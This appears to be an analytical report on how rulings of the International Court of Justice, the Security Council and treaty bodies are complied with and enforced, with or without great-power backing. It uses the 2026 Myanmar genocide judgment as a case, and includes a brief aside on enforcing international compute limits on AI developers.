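# Enforcing the rulings of international bodies, with and without great-power backing

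## What counts as a ruling, as compliance and as enforcement

International courts, the Security Council of the United Nations (UN) and several treaty agencies issue decisions that bind states, but none of them has a police force. A national court can send a bailiff to collect from a debtor it has ordered to pay, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, has no such officers. Some states still obey its orders, some obey late or in part, and some refuse. Researchers who study enforcement ask who or what makes such orders effective, and how much depends on whether the most powerful states help, do nothing or resist.

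On 19 November 2026 the ICJ held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2016 and 2017. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), Myanmar must now pass a law against genocide, investigate and punish the perpetrators, give assurances that it will not repeat the crime, let the refugees come home safely, and pay compensation where it cannot restore what they lost. Within about a week Min Aung Hlaing, Myanmar's president, who commanded the army at the time of the killings, announced that his country would not comply with the "inappropriate" parts of the ruling. He did not specify which parts, according to Wittner's opinion column *Crime and Punishment on the International Level*.

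### Which decisions bind

A ruling is a decision by an international court, council or agency that legally binds the state it addresses. International bodies also issue much that is not binding, and news reports often fail to distinguish between the two.

The Myanmar decision is a judgment. It ends the case, no appeal lies against it, and it binds the parties to that case and nobody else. (There is a small exception. Eleven other members of the Genocide Convention intervened in the case on how to read the treaty, and the Court's reading now binds them too.)

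ICJ judgments take years, and Gambia waited seven for the result of the case it filed against Myanmar in November 2019. Because a party can do irreparable damage in the meantime, the Court may issue provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect each side's rights until the final judgment. Ukraine asked for such an order two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. The following month, the Court told Russia to "immediately suspend the military operations", and Russia refused (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025, *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*). It was unsettled whether provisional measures were binding until 2001, when the Court ruled that they are in *LaGrand*, a case between Germany and the United States. The Court reasoned that the power to issue interim orders exists to safeguard the parties' rights, so the orders must bind. The Court can also ask a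 state to report on what it has done to obey, as it asked Myanmar to do in 2020. A recent change to the Court's rules writes down this power and calls for the Court to publish the reports as soon as possible. A commentator on the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, expects the change to make such monitoring more common.

An advisory opinion looks much like a judgment but is not binding. The General Assembly, the Security Council and certain other UN bodies may put a legal question to the ICJ, and no state is a defendant. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the Court found that the climate treaties set binding obligations for states to protect the environment from greenhouse-gas emissions, according to its president's summary in the United Nations' *President of International Court of Justice Cites Judicial Organ's Legal Duties*. Those obligations come from the treaties,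 which bind the states that joined them, and the opinion only explains what the treaties require. An opinion can still carry political weight. Kouchakji's *Climate crisis* reports that in May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution to put the climate opinion into practice. A separate agreement can also make an opinion binding, as the constitution of the International Labour Organization does for the opinions that agency requests.

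The Security Council is a political body, not a court. It has fifteen members, and each of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council decided that every state must stop trading with Iraq. This bound even states with no part in the dispute, a far wider reach than that of an ICJ judgment. The Council can also make recommendations, which states are free to ignore.

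An inspection body checks whether states keep a treaty and reports violations to a political organ. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its governing board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and voted in February 2006 to report the matter to the Security Council. Such a finding establishes a breach. The treaty determines whether the finding also obliges the state to do something new, and others must impose any penalty.

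### How a state consents to the Court

The ICJ hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Every UN member is automatically a party to the Court's Statute, which gives it access to the Court, but it must consent to jurisdiction separately. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014) describes four ways to consent. Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Lithuania, Japan and Botswana produced it for diplomats.

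A state may file a declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. Iceland filed one in February 2026, which brought the total to seventy-five by Karsu's (2026) count in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*. The UN has 193 members, so well over half have no declaration in force. A declaration by itself doesn't commit a state to much, because the state can attach reservations. Canada narrowed its declaration in August 2023 and now requires six months' written notice before another state sues it. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls the result an effective withdrawal.

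States can also consent through a treaty. Hundreds of treaties contain a clause that sends disputes about their meaning or application to the ICJ. Gambia used the clause in the Genocide Convention to bring Myanmar to court, although Gambia had no direct connection with the crimes. Two states may instead sign a special agreement that refers a single dispute to the court, such as one over the course of a border. A state that has not consented beforehand may also agree to answer a case after another state has filed it.

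A great power's simplest protection against a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) is to withhold consent, because the Court then cannot decide the case, and the great powers have consented sparingly. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in force. The United Nations register of declarations lists the United States in square brackets because its acceptance has ended. China and the United States also joined the Genocide Convention with reservations to the clause that gives the Court jurisdiction. Russia has no such reservation today, so Ukraine could sue it under the same clause used against Myanmar. On the day of the Myanmar judgment, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States, meeting in Shenzhen, declared the principle of state consent to be "of paramount importance".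 Their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), also warns the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals and not states, and "other similar bodies" against abusing their jurisdiction, but it does not name the ICJ.

### What Article 94 of the Charter provides

Under Article 94(1) of the UN Charter, each UN member "undertakes to comply with the decision" of the ICJ in any case to which it is a party. If a state fails to perform its obligations under a judgment, Article 94(2) provides that the other party "may have recourse to the Security Council", which may, "if it deems ..." to give effect to the judgment.

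Under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter, only the other party in the case, which in the Myanmar case means Gambia, may ask the Security Council to act. The Council has no duty to respond, and if it does, it may choose between advice and a binding decision. Garay and colleagues trace this design to 1945, when the drafters feared that open defiance of the Court could create new political tensions. They wanted a political body to be able to act at once, but left it full discretion over whether to do so. Article 94 also requires states to comply with a "decision" but provides for recourse to the Council over a "judgment". Provisional measures plainly fall under the duty to comply, but the wording makes it less clear whether a state can take a breach of them to the Council under Article 94.

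A binding measure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, and the Council has never adopted one under Article 94. The Myanmar judgment will again test whether it will. Associated Press' *Rights groups urge sanctions after top UN court finds Myanmar committed genocide* reports that the Council scheduled closed consultations and then a private meeting for 7 December at the United Kingdom's request. Council members can call such meetings on their own initiative, so these don't mean that Gambia has used its right under Article 94.

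### Compliance, enforcement and effectiveness

Compliance means doing what a ruling requires, for whatever reason. A government that pays compensation complies whether it does so because it fears sanctions, because its own courts insist, or because it had meant to pay anyway. Compliance may be full, partial or late, and when a ruling is complex it helps to assess each order separately. Myanmar's government could pass a genocide statute in a week, but it could not bring the refugees home on its own even if it wanted to. The Arakan Army, an armed group that fights the government, controls most of Rakhine State, where the Rohingya lived.

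Observers repeatedly risk mistaking compliance on paper for compliance in practice. After the Court's interim order of 2020, Myanmar issued presidential directives to its officials, purportedly to carry out the order, but attacks on the Rohingya continued. Counting the directives would have suggested some compliance, although there was very little in Rakhine State.

Enforcement is action by others that penalizes a state, firm or person for not complying, or that carries out the ruling directly, for instance by seizing a debtor state's property and handing it to the winner. The sanctions on Myanmar's oil and gas that campaigners now demand would count as enforcement if governments imposed them because Myanmar had defied the Court. A General Assembly resolution calling on Myanmar to comply would not count by itself, since it does Myanmar no harm beyond embarrassment. Enforcement can fail, and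 parties often comply without it, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

Effectiveness, a third concept, is how far a rule or ruling changes what a state does, compared with what it would have done otherwise. To see how this differs from compliance, suppose a treaty caps each member's annual fish catch at 100,000 tonnes.

| | Catch without the treaty | Catch under the treaty | Complies? | Change due to the treaty |
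|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 80,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes | Yes | None |
| State B | 200,000 tonnes | 120,000 tonnes | No | 80,000 tonnes fewer |

State A complies fully with the treaty without having changed its behaviour because of it, while State B is in breach even though the treaty has cut its catch by two fifths. Ranking the two by compliance would therefore give the wrong idea of where the treaty works. Compliance can be checked against the text of a ruling, but effectiveness has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the ruling. Most of the disagreement is over that estimate.

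This matters particularly for powerful states, because a great power that helps to write a rule can choose one it already intended to follow. Its later compliance is then weak evidence that the rule could make it do something it disliked.

### Great powers and their four stances

A great power is a state that can seriously harm most others and withstand the harm they can do to it. This definition is more useful than the 1945 meaning of "Great Powers", which was the five states that obtained the veto and permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Those five remain the main examples, above all the United States and China, though having the veto does not correspond exactly to having this capacity. France and China can each block a Council resolution, but France has much less to threaten or offer a state in Asia.

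A great power can take one of four stances towards a particular ruling.

| Stance | What the great power does |
|---|---|
| Opposing | Works to stop others from carrying out the ruling: vetoes measures, shields the loser with money or arms, punishes the court or those who help it |
| Standing aside | Neither helps nor hinders: abstains, leaves its veto unused, keeps trading with both sides |
| Supporting | Votes for measures, presses the loser to comply, pays part of the cost of inspection or sanctions |
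| Executing | Imposes the cost or carries out the ruling itself: cuts off trade, freezes or seizes assets, makes arrests, sends forces |

Great-power backing ranges from standing aside to enforcing a ruling directly. Standing aside counts because a single veto can stop the Security Council, so the other members can act only if the great power chooses not to use its veto.

The scale classifies states by their conduct, not their speeches, and the Myanmar case shows why. The Times of Israel's *France calls for UN Security Council action* (2026) reports that France has called for a Council meeting and insisted that Myanmar implement the judgment, which makes France a supporter. The United Kingdom is also a supporter. It expelled Myanmar's defence attaché after the judgment, but this small penalty is hard to call enforcement because Myanmar had not yet had time to disobey. According to Wittner,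 China, Russia and the United States have all criticised the judgment, but a state that only criticises is still standing aside. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, told the Associated Press that he expected more than criticism. China has discouraged the Council from acting on Myanmar since 2021, and he found it hard to imagine Beijing or Moscow supporting any attempt at enforcement. If either vetoed such an attempt, it would count as opposing. The United States is harder to place. According to Human Rights Watch, its officials pressed the ICJ and its judges about the legal threshold for genocide before the judgment, which was an attempt to shape the ruling when there was not yet one to obstruct.

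### Why the question arises for AI

Any international agreement that set binding limits on artificial intelligence would raise similar questions. The limits would probably apply to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Specialised chips in data centres supply this power, and engineers measure its use in floating-point operations (FLOP). The limits would first affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

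Most of those companies are American or Chinese. Their chips depend on suppliers in a few other places, notably Taiwan, where factories make the most advanced processors, and the Netherlands, which builds the machines those factories need. A handful of governments could therefore do most of the enforcing. Two of them, the United States and China, are permanent members of the Security Council and have not given the ICJ general consent to judge them. An international body that wanted to restrain a developer in either country would ordinarily have to go through that country's government.

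## Why a state obeys a ruling that no one can force on it

An international ruling usually takes effect only if the losing government decides to carry it out. A common explanation is that the government complies if obeying the ruling would leave it no worse off than defying it.

### The losing state's choice

The comparison fits in one line:

C ≤ R + B + pS

C is the harm to the state from complying, such as paying compensation, losing territory or angering voters. The right-hand side adds up the harm from defying the ruling. R is the damage to the state's reputation, B is the value of the cooperation that other states would withdraw, and S is the harm a sanction would do. Since a sanction may never come, the formula multiplies S by p, the probability that somebody imposes one.

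Suppose a state would lose C = 10 by complying with a ruling. Defying it would lose the state R = 2 in reputation and B = 3 in cooperation, plus S = 20 if a sanction followed, which has probability p. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real ruling. Lost reputation and cooperation come to 5, so the state complies only if the expected loss from a sanction, pS, is at least another 5. That requires p to be at least 5/20, or 0.25. In general, the state complies if p is at least (C − R − B)/S.

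| Situation | C | p | Cost of defiance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great power shields the state | 10 | 0.05 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | Defies |
| A determined enforcer threatens it | 10 | 0.5 | 2 + 3 + 10 = 15 | Complies |
| The ruling is cheap and nobody threatens a sanction | 4 | 0 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | Complies |

In the first two rows the state and the ruling are the same, and only the likelihood of a sanction differs. The third row matters for reading compliance statistics, because a court that issues mostly cheap rulings will have a good record without any enforcement. (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this doubt about treaties in general.)

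A protector can lower p and also raise the level p must reach before the state complies. If it replaces some of the trade that the state loses, so that B falls from 3 to 1, the state complies only when p reaches 0.35. If it also lends enough to halve the damage from a sanction, the threshold rises to 0.7, and the determined enforcer in the table fails to secure compliance.

The probability of a sanction also depends on whether anyone can detect a breach. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of oil tankers. From 1954, treaties limited the oil that a tanker could discharge with its ballast water, but nobody could easily check what a captain did at sea, and compliance was disappointing. In 1978 the UN's shipping agency instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks. The tanks were expensive, but any port official could see whether a ship had them, and compliance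 came close to 100 percent.

### The enforcer's choice

So far we have treated p as fixed, but it depends on what other states do. Suppose sanctioning a violator would benefit each of ten states by 1, but the state imposing the sanction would lose 4. The total benefit of 10 exceeds the loss, but a state that acted alone would end up 3 worse off. Each therefore waits for another to act, and the violator can expect p to be close to zero. If one large state gains 6 from the same sanction, it will impose the sanction itself because it still comes out 2 ahead, and the others will benefit without contributing.

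Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls this the sanctioners' dilemma and adds a political cost to the material one. Other governments may regard a sanction as bullying and oppose it, or cooperate less with the enforcer elsewhere. In the example, a political cost above 2 would stop the large state. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on these other governments. In Thompson's model, they weigh the blame for supporting an action that looks unlawful against the trouble of offending a powerful country, which can offer them a deal for their support.

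A court without police can still have some influence over enforcement. Its ruling clarifies the rule and establishes who broke it, so other states have less reason to suspect the enforcer's motives. An international institution's approval can also bring in material support. Thompson notes that the United States received a vast array of contributions, in cash and in kind, when it led the effort to reverse Iraq's invasion of Kuwait with the Security Council's backing.

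Great-power backing thus supplies a state with enough at stake to act first and enough strength to lose little by imposing the sanction. The great power may also gain from a reputation for toughness, or fear that one unpunished breach will encourage others. But it is not a reliable enforcer. If a ruling protects the rights of a small, distant country, the great power may gain no more from enforcing it than any other state would. And if the violator is also a great power and can hit back, the enforcer might lose 15 instead of 4 by imposing the sanction, and 15 is more than all ten states together would gain.

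A coalition can sometimes replace the large state. If all ten split the cost of 4, each pays 0.4 for a gain of 1, and even five states would pay only 0.8 each. The difficulty is that every member would rather let the rest pay. Standing rules help by settling the response before anyone has broken the law:

- Members can agree that a sanction follows automatically unless they vote to stop it, which spares them from having to assemble a coalition each time.
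- They can let the injured state suspend benefits that it owes the violator, so that the state with most to gain decides whether to act.
- They can each stop sharing the benefits of cooperation with the violator, which is exclusion.

A great power can still keep such rules out of a treaty, or refuse to join.

### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

Andrew Guzman, a law professor, developed the fullest account of why a selfish state might comply without being coerced. In *Reputation and International Law* (2008), he argues that a reputation for compliance is valuable because it makes a state's promises credible, and states need credible promises to cooperate. His book of the same year, *How International Law Works*, combines reputation with reciprocity, the fear that others will stop cooperating in return, and retaliation, the fear that they will punish. Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation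 correspond roughly to R, B and pS.

According to Thompson, the book relies mainly on reputation because reciprocity and retaliation often fail. Reciprocity does not work when nobody can exclude the violator from the benefit, such as cleaner air. It also fails when a government mistreats its own people, because other governments cannot credibly threaten to mistreat their own people in response. Retaliation is often too burdensome for the state that would carry it out, and when many states share the injury, each leaves it to the others to retaliate.

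Guzman concedes that reputation has limits too. It matters less when vital security interests are at stake. A pariah state has little reputation left to lose, and some governments care more about looking tough or standing by an ally. If the facts or the rules are unclear, other states cannot tell whether a breach reflects the government's character. Guzman concludes that reputation operates at the margin, and that margin can be narrow. In the worked example, with no sanction in prospect, a reputation worth 2 changes the decision only when the state would lose between 3 and 5 by complying.

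Other scholars think this definition of reputation is too narrow. *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties* tests the theory on human rights agreements and concludes that explaining why states join them requires a broader idea of reputation. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* objects that theorists usually count only the harm of being left out of future treaties, which would imply that law is powerless in security disputes. It proposes that a violation also signals to other states that the violator is a threat. If so, R could be large in some of the disputes where Guzman expects it to be small.

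### Breaches that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes doubt that most breaches are calculated. Governments have limited time, so they follow an existing rule unless something makes them reconsider it. They also helped write the treaties they join, and their officials generally accept that treaties bind. On this view, compliance is normal, and a breach usually occurs because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed.

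The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, shows how states can fail to comply because they lack the means. It required members to report their yearly consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the layer, and four years later only about half had reported fully. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. Wealthy governments have trouble too. Inspectors in Iraq discovered that its nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, even though both countries had export controls meant to prevent such sales.

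Threatening a state that cannot comply achieves nothing, but money and expertise lower C, its cost of complying. In the worked example, aid worth 5 cuts C from 10 to 5, and the state then obeys without any threat. The disadvantage of aid is that somebody must always pay for it, whereas a threat that works costs the enforcer nothing because the enforcer never has to carry it out.

Chayes and Chayes recommend persistent questioning of governments that could comply but don't. The other parties demand an explanation and test each excuse until the government must either comply or openly admit the breach. Their main example is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defence allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward, and this one stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow claimed for years that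 the radar tracked satellites. Washington kept raising the matter and linked it to progress on future arms control agreements, but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually acknowledged the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

The theory concerns treaties and needs some adjustment for rulings. A judgment settles much of the ambiguity about a state's obligations, so a state that loses in court cannot as easily claim it misunderstood them. Lack of means is still an obstacle, as with the return of the Rohingya refugees to Myanmar. Chayes and Chayes accept that egregious violations may call for coercion. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs describes the wider "managerial school" associated with them as holding that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant.

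### Rules that become domestic law

In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), Harold Hongju Koh, another law professor, explains compliance by looking at what happens inside the state. He describes three steps. First, an activist group, a company or a foreign government brings a dispute before a court or some other official body. The dispute then produces an interpretation of the international rule. Finally, domestic judges, legislators and civil servants build that interpretation into their own law and routines. As Hakimi restates the theory, this legal process gets states into the habit of complying.

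Once a rule is part of domestic law, a government that defies it has to fight its own courts and officials. One could add this to the inequality as another disadvantage of defiance. Koh's point is broader, because officials who routinely apply a rule may never ask whether breaking it would benefit the government.

This can happen within a great power. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a missile defence system in space, and Congress insisted that the tests comply with the traditional reading of the same 1972 treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check every proposed test against detailed internal rules. Chayes and Chayes, who describe the case, report that the unit applied these rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. The treaty therefore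 restrained the programme only as the American government's own lawyers interpreted it.

Domestic law can also release a government from its obligations. A US appeals court held in 1972 that Congress may denounce treaties and that the other branches can do nothing about it. In a country without independent courts, there may be nobody to hold the government to its obligations.

### The sceptical reply

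Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner reject much of this in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They agree that states often act as the law requires, but deny that the law is the reason. They describe four situations that can look like obedience. A state may do what it wanted to do anyway. Several states may settle on a shared convention because all prefer having one. Two states may keep a bargain because each can respond to cheating by cheating too. A strong state may force a weak one to comply. Thompson places Goldsmith and Posner with the realists, who explain international politics by power and interest and hold that states comply when doing so requires no sacrifice or when powerful states promote compliance. Posner and John Yoo take a similar view of courts in *A Theory of International Adjudication* (2004), calling tribunals "simple problem-solving devices" that do not transform states'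 interests.

The sceptics expect R in the inequality to be small, so they think a state will obey a demanding ruling only where another state can retaliate in kind or a powerful state makes p high. Against rival explanations, they can reply that Guzman himself grants that reputation works only at the margin, that the good compliance record Chayes and Chayes assume could mean that treaties demand little, and that governments may write into domestic law mainly the rules they already liked.

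Sceptics who infer a state's interests from what it did make their theory impossible to disprove, because any act of compliance then counts as being in the state's interest. Chayes and Chayes make this criticism, and add that governments would hardly spend years negotiating the wording of treaties if they did not expect the wording to constrain them.

### What evidence would tell these accounts apart

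A high overall rate of compliance would fit all four explanations, and the rate is also hard to measure. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes know of nobody who has supplied evidence for this claim. They ask how one would count Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but consistently respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

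More specific comparisons would be more useful.

| Explanation | What should increase compliance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The state needs others to trust its promises | States that defy rulings get equally good terms in later treaties |
| Ambiguity and incapacity | Clearer orders, more time, money and expertise | States with clear orders and ample means defy just as often |
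| Domestic law | Independent courts and officials already apply the rule | Governments with such courts defy costly rulings as often as those without |
| Interest and power | Complying is cheap, or a powerful state applies pressure | States regularly obey costly rulings that no powerful state supports |

The best test of whether great-power backing matters would be a dispute in which a great power changed sides while the ruling stayed the same. If the losing state then changed course, and its means and domestic politics had not changed, that would be good evidence that the backing mattered. Such cases are rare, and individual cases often fit several explanations. Japan gave up its objections to a ban on the ivory trade in 1989, and a senior Japanese official said the country wanted to avoid isolation. But the United States had hinted at trade sanctions, and the other parties had threatened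 not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto, so coercion could explain the decision as well as reputation could.

Counting sanctions makes enforcement look weaker than it is, as Thompson explains. A credible threat makes a state comply before anyone imposes a sanction, so successful threats leave little trace, and the recorded sanctions come mostly from difficult cases in which the threat had already failed. A long period without sanctions may mean either that states needed no pressure or that the pressure worked.

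## How often international courts are obeyed

Nobody keeps an official record of what states do after they lose at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The Court publishes detailed information about its cases up to the judgment, but one of its judges, Robert Jennings, complained that it is hard to find out what happened next. Llamzon (2007), who quotes the complaint in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, is one of several scholars who have tried to reconstruct the record from news reports and diplomatic histories. Published compliance rates range from 97 percent to less than 40 percent, mostly because scholars counted different decisions and differed on how much a state had to do to count as complying.

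### Counts of final judgments

In a 2004 book, Constanze Schulte looked for judgments that the loser had openly and wilfully disregarded. Colter Paulson, writing the same year, used a stricter definition, under which a state complied fully only if it accepted the judgment as final and performed its obligations reasonably and in good faith. Webb, in *Patience and Perseverance*, applies Paulson's definition to a later decade. Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, required both sides to accept a decision and carry it out. They counted only disputes over territory, rivers and the sea, but included decisions of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor between the world wars.

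| Count | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte | ICJ judgments from 1946 | Open defiance in 4 cases |
| Paulson, earlier period | ICJ judgments, 1946 to 1987 | Full compliance with 80 percent |
| Paulson, later period | ICJ judgments, 1987 to 2004 | Full compliance with 60 percent |
| Mitchell and Hensel | 29 decisions of both courts, 1923 to May 2007 | 25 obeyed, 3 obeyed after a further case, 1 not obeyed |
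| Webb | 20 ICJ judgments, 2013 to 2023 | 5 full compliance, 4 partial, 4 none, 5 imposed no obligation, 2 unexplained |

Schulte's four cases are *Corfu Channel*, in which Albania refused to pay Britain after British warships struck mines; *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, which Iceland lost to Britain and West Germany; the *Tehran hostages* case, which Iran lost to the United States; and *Nicaragua*, which the United States lost. Garay and colleagues quote her view that even in these cases the loser eventually complied in part, or events made the ruling less important. According to Posner and Yoo's *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005), Albania settled with Britain in 1992, forty-three years after the judgment. A list of open refusals leaves out governments that accept a judgment and then stall, so it makes compliance with the Court's rulings look better. Jonathan Charney used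 a broader measure in 1987 and found that in 10 of 28 disputes a state had refused either to take part in the case or to comply.

Compliance appears to have worsened after 1987 in Paulson's figures, but the later group is small. Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, count fourteen cases in it, nine with full compliance (64 percent, slightly above the figure usually quoted) and five with partial compliance. These judgments have also had less time to be carried out than the older ones, and two of the five partial cases improved soon after Paulson published. El Salvador and Honduras finished marking their border in 2006, and in the same year Nigeria agreed to withdraw from the Bakassi Peninsula, which the Court had awarded to Cameroon. If both now count as full compliance, the later rate rises to eleven of fourteen, or 79 percent, and the decline almost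 disappears.

The 97 percent figure comes from Mitchell and Hensel's table and includes the three disputes that returned to court before both sides complied. It does not contradict Schulte, because the table does not cover three of her four cases. *Corfu Channel* was about compensation, and the Tehran and Nicaragua cases were not territorial claims. Her fourth case, *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, is in the table but is counted as compliance. Mitchell and Hensel also disagree with Paulson about Libya, which withdrew its troops from the Aouzou Strip in 1994 after the Court awarded the territory to Chad. Reports later surfaced of Libyan nationals and Libyan-backed rebels in the area, so Paulson treated compliance as partial, while Mitchell and Hensel counted the case as compliance.

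Both sides eventually complied in all nine of the table's disputes between non-democracies, which casts doubt on the idea that only democracies obey courts. The table's single failure was a dispute between two democracies, Hungary and Slovakia, over a dam on the Danube.

Webb's results look far worse, and need some care. Her four categories add up to eighteen judgments, not twenty, and she never explains the other two. Her notes identify only seventeen, because she counts four judgments with no compliance but names three. Five of the eighteen required nothing of the loser. That leaves thirteen judgments that a state could have obeyed or defied:

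- States complied fully with five of the thirteen, or 38 percent.
- They complied at least in part with nine, or 69 percent.
- If the two missing judgments also imposed obligations, the rate of full compliance could be anywhere from 33 to 47 percent.

Some of her classifications are also provisional. She counts Uganda as fully compliant for paying the first of five yearly instalments of $65 million to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. She counts the United States as non-compliant with a March 2023 judgment on frozen Iranian assets because nobody had reported talks on compensation by that October. Any decade of recent judgments will include many such unfinished cases. Still, her list is hard to reconcile with the 2018 claim by Abdulqawi Yusuf, then the Court's president, that compliance was "nearly total".

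### Interim orders

States obey provisional measures, the Court's binding interim orders, less often than judgments. In a 2023 count cited by Garay and colleagues, Matei Alexianu put compliance with these orders at around 50 percent and falling as the Court took on more controversial cases. Schulte had already found a stark contrast between compliance with interim orders and with judgments in 2004. Some of the defiance predates the *LaGrand* judgment of 2001, which confirmed that the orders are binding, but compliance has also fallen recently, so doubt about their legal force cannot be the main problem.

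Timing helps explain why states obey the International Court of Justice's final judgments more often than its interim orders. A final judgment comes years after the events, when the government that started the dispute may have left office, whereas an interim order comes during the dispute and may tell a government to halt a military offensive, as the orders to Russia over Ukraine and to Israel over Gaza did. The Court also issues interim orders much more often than it used to, with ten in its first fifty years and eight in the twelve months to July 2024.

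Small and medium-sized states also ignore interim orders, as Myanmar largely did with the one it received in 2020. The November 2026 judgment against Myanmar is too recent to be included in any of these counts. Armenia sued Azerbaijan in 2021 under the treaty against racial discrimination, and the Court made five interim orders over the next three years. Azerbaijan failed to comply with several, and possibly all, of them, according to Garay and colleagues.

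Until recently, outsiders could not easily check what a state claimed to have done. The Court decided in December 2020 that committees of three judges would help monitor interim orders, but Webb notes that neither the states' reports nor the committees' reactions were public. A new rule on publishing the reports, in force since February 2026, should make later counts of compliance more reliable and give the winning state something specific to challenge. But the rule can help only where the Court asks for reports, and it did not ask Russia for any and turned down requests from both Armenia and Azerbaijan.

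### Stakes, clarity and time

Outside Europe, the tribunals that decide disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have the best compliance record. Webb found fifteen final decisions, and states appear to have complied with all but one, generally quite quickly. The exception is the 2016 award on the South China Sea, which China rejected. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire set up a joint committee to carry out their boundary ruling within a month of it. India's Supreme Court ended the prosecution of Italian marines about a year after a tribunal found them immune. Even Russia, which boycotted a case brought by the Netherlands, agreed to a settlement two years after the tribunal awarded 5.4 million euros against it.

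Webb suggests that these disputes are often technical and turn on a single question, such as where a line runs or whether a state must release a ship. The parties can also choose among several forums. Myanmar's record fits her explanation. She lists it as having complied with a 2012 ruling on its sea boundary with Bangladesh, eight years before it disregarded the order to protect the Rohingya. The comparison is imperfect because Myanmar's government had changed in between, but the boundary ruling, unlike the later order, also did not require the army to change how it fought.

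A vague order makes it easier for the loser to claim compliance. In 2022 the Court told Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan ships in Nicaragua's waters. Colombian representatives replied that the judges had never told Colombia's navy to leave. The order in the Danube case was also vague, since the Court mainly told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith over how to carry out an old treaty. Neither could do that alone, and each could blame the other for the delay. These cases support Chayes and Chayes, who expect many breaches to come from unclear obligations. Reluctance could also explain them, because a government that dislikes a ruling has an incentive to read it as ambiguous.

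Domestic courts can delay or block compliance. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italian judges had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi crimes. Italy's parliament apparently complied by passing a law to bar such claims. In 2014 the Constitutional Court declared the ICJ's ruling incompatible with the victims' constitutional right to a remedy, and an Italian court later ordered the seizure of German property in Rome. Germany sued again in April 2022. The next day Italy created a compensation fund for the victims, and Germany dropped its request for an interim order within a week. This complicates Koh's account, in which domestic institutions lead a state to obey international law, because independent judges will hold a government to that law only if they think their own constitution allows it.

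Some judgments also take longer to carry out. A state can pay a fixed sum in a day, but handing over territory means withdrawing troops, marking a border and making arrangements for the people who live there. Webb therefore proposes asking whether a state complied without undue delay, taking into account how complex the task was and who caused any delay. This is fairer to governments than a fixed deadline, though it gives whoever is assessing compliance more discretion.

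Late compliance may also have little to do with the ruling. The Court found in 2011 that Greece had broken an agreement by opposing Macedonia's entry into NATO, the Western military alliance. In February 2019 Greece became the first member to ratify that entry, which Webb counts as compliance. But Greece had objected because of the country's name, and by then Macedonia had agreed to change it to North Macedonia.

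### Weak losers and weak winners

Llamzon found no open defiance of a final judgment between the *Nicaragua* case of 1986 and his study in 2007, and Heather Jones found the same in 2012. That changed in 2021, when the Court drew a boundary in the Indian Ocean between Kenya and Somalia. Kenya rejected the judgment and maintained that its earlier line was still valid. Kenya is not a great power, but Somalia has few means of forcing it to comply.

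Great-power backing is not sufficient to make a smaller state comply promptly with a judgment. In three of the four cases on Schulte's list, a permanent member of the Security Council won against a smaller state: Britain against Albania, Britain (with West Germany) against Iceland, and the United States against Iran. Each winner had a strong interest in enforcing its judgment, but none obtained prompt compliance. Britain withheld gold that belonged to Albania and still waited four decades for a settlement. Three cases are too few to establish how smaller states usually respond to great powers, especially since a loser that was easily frightened would have obeyed and never reached the list.

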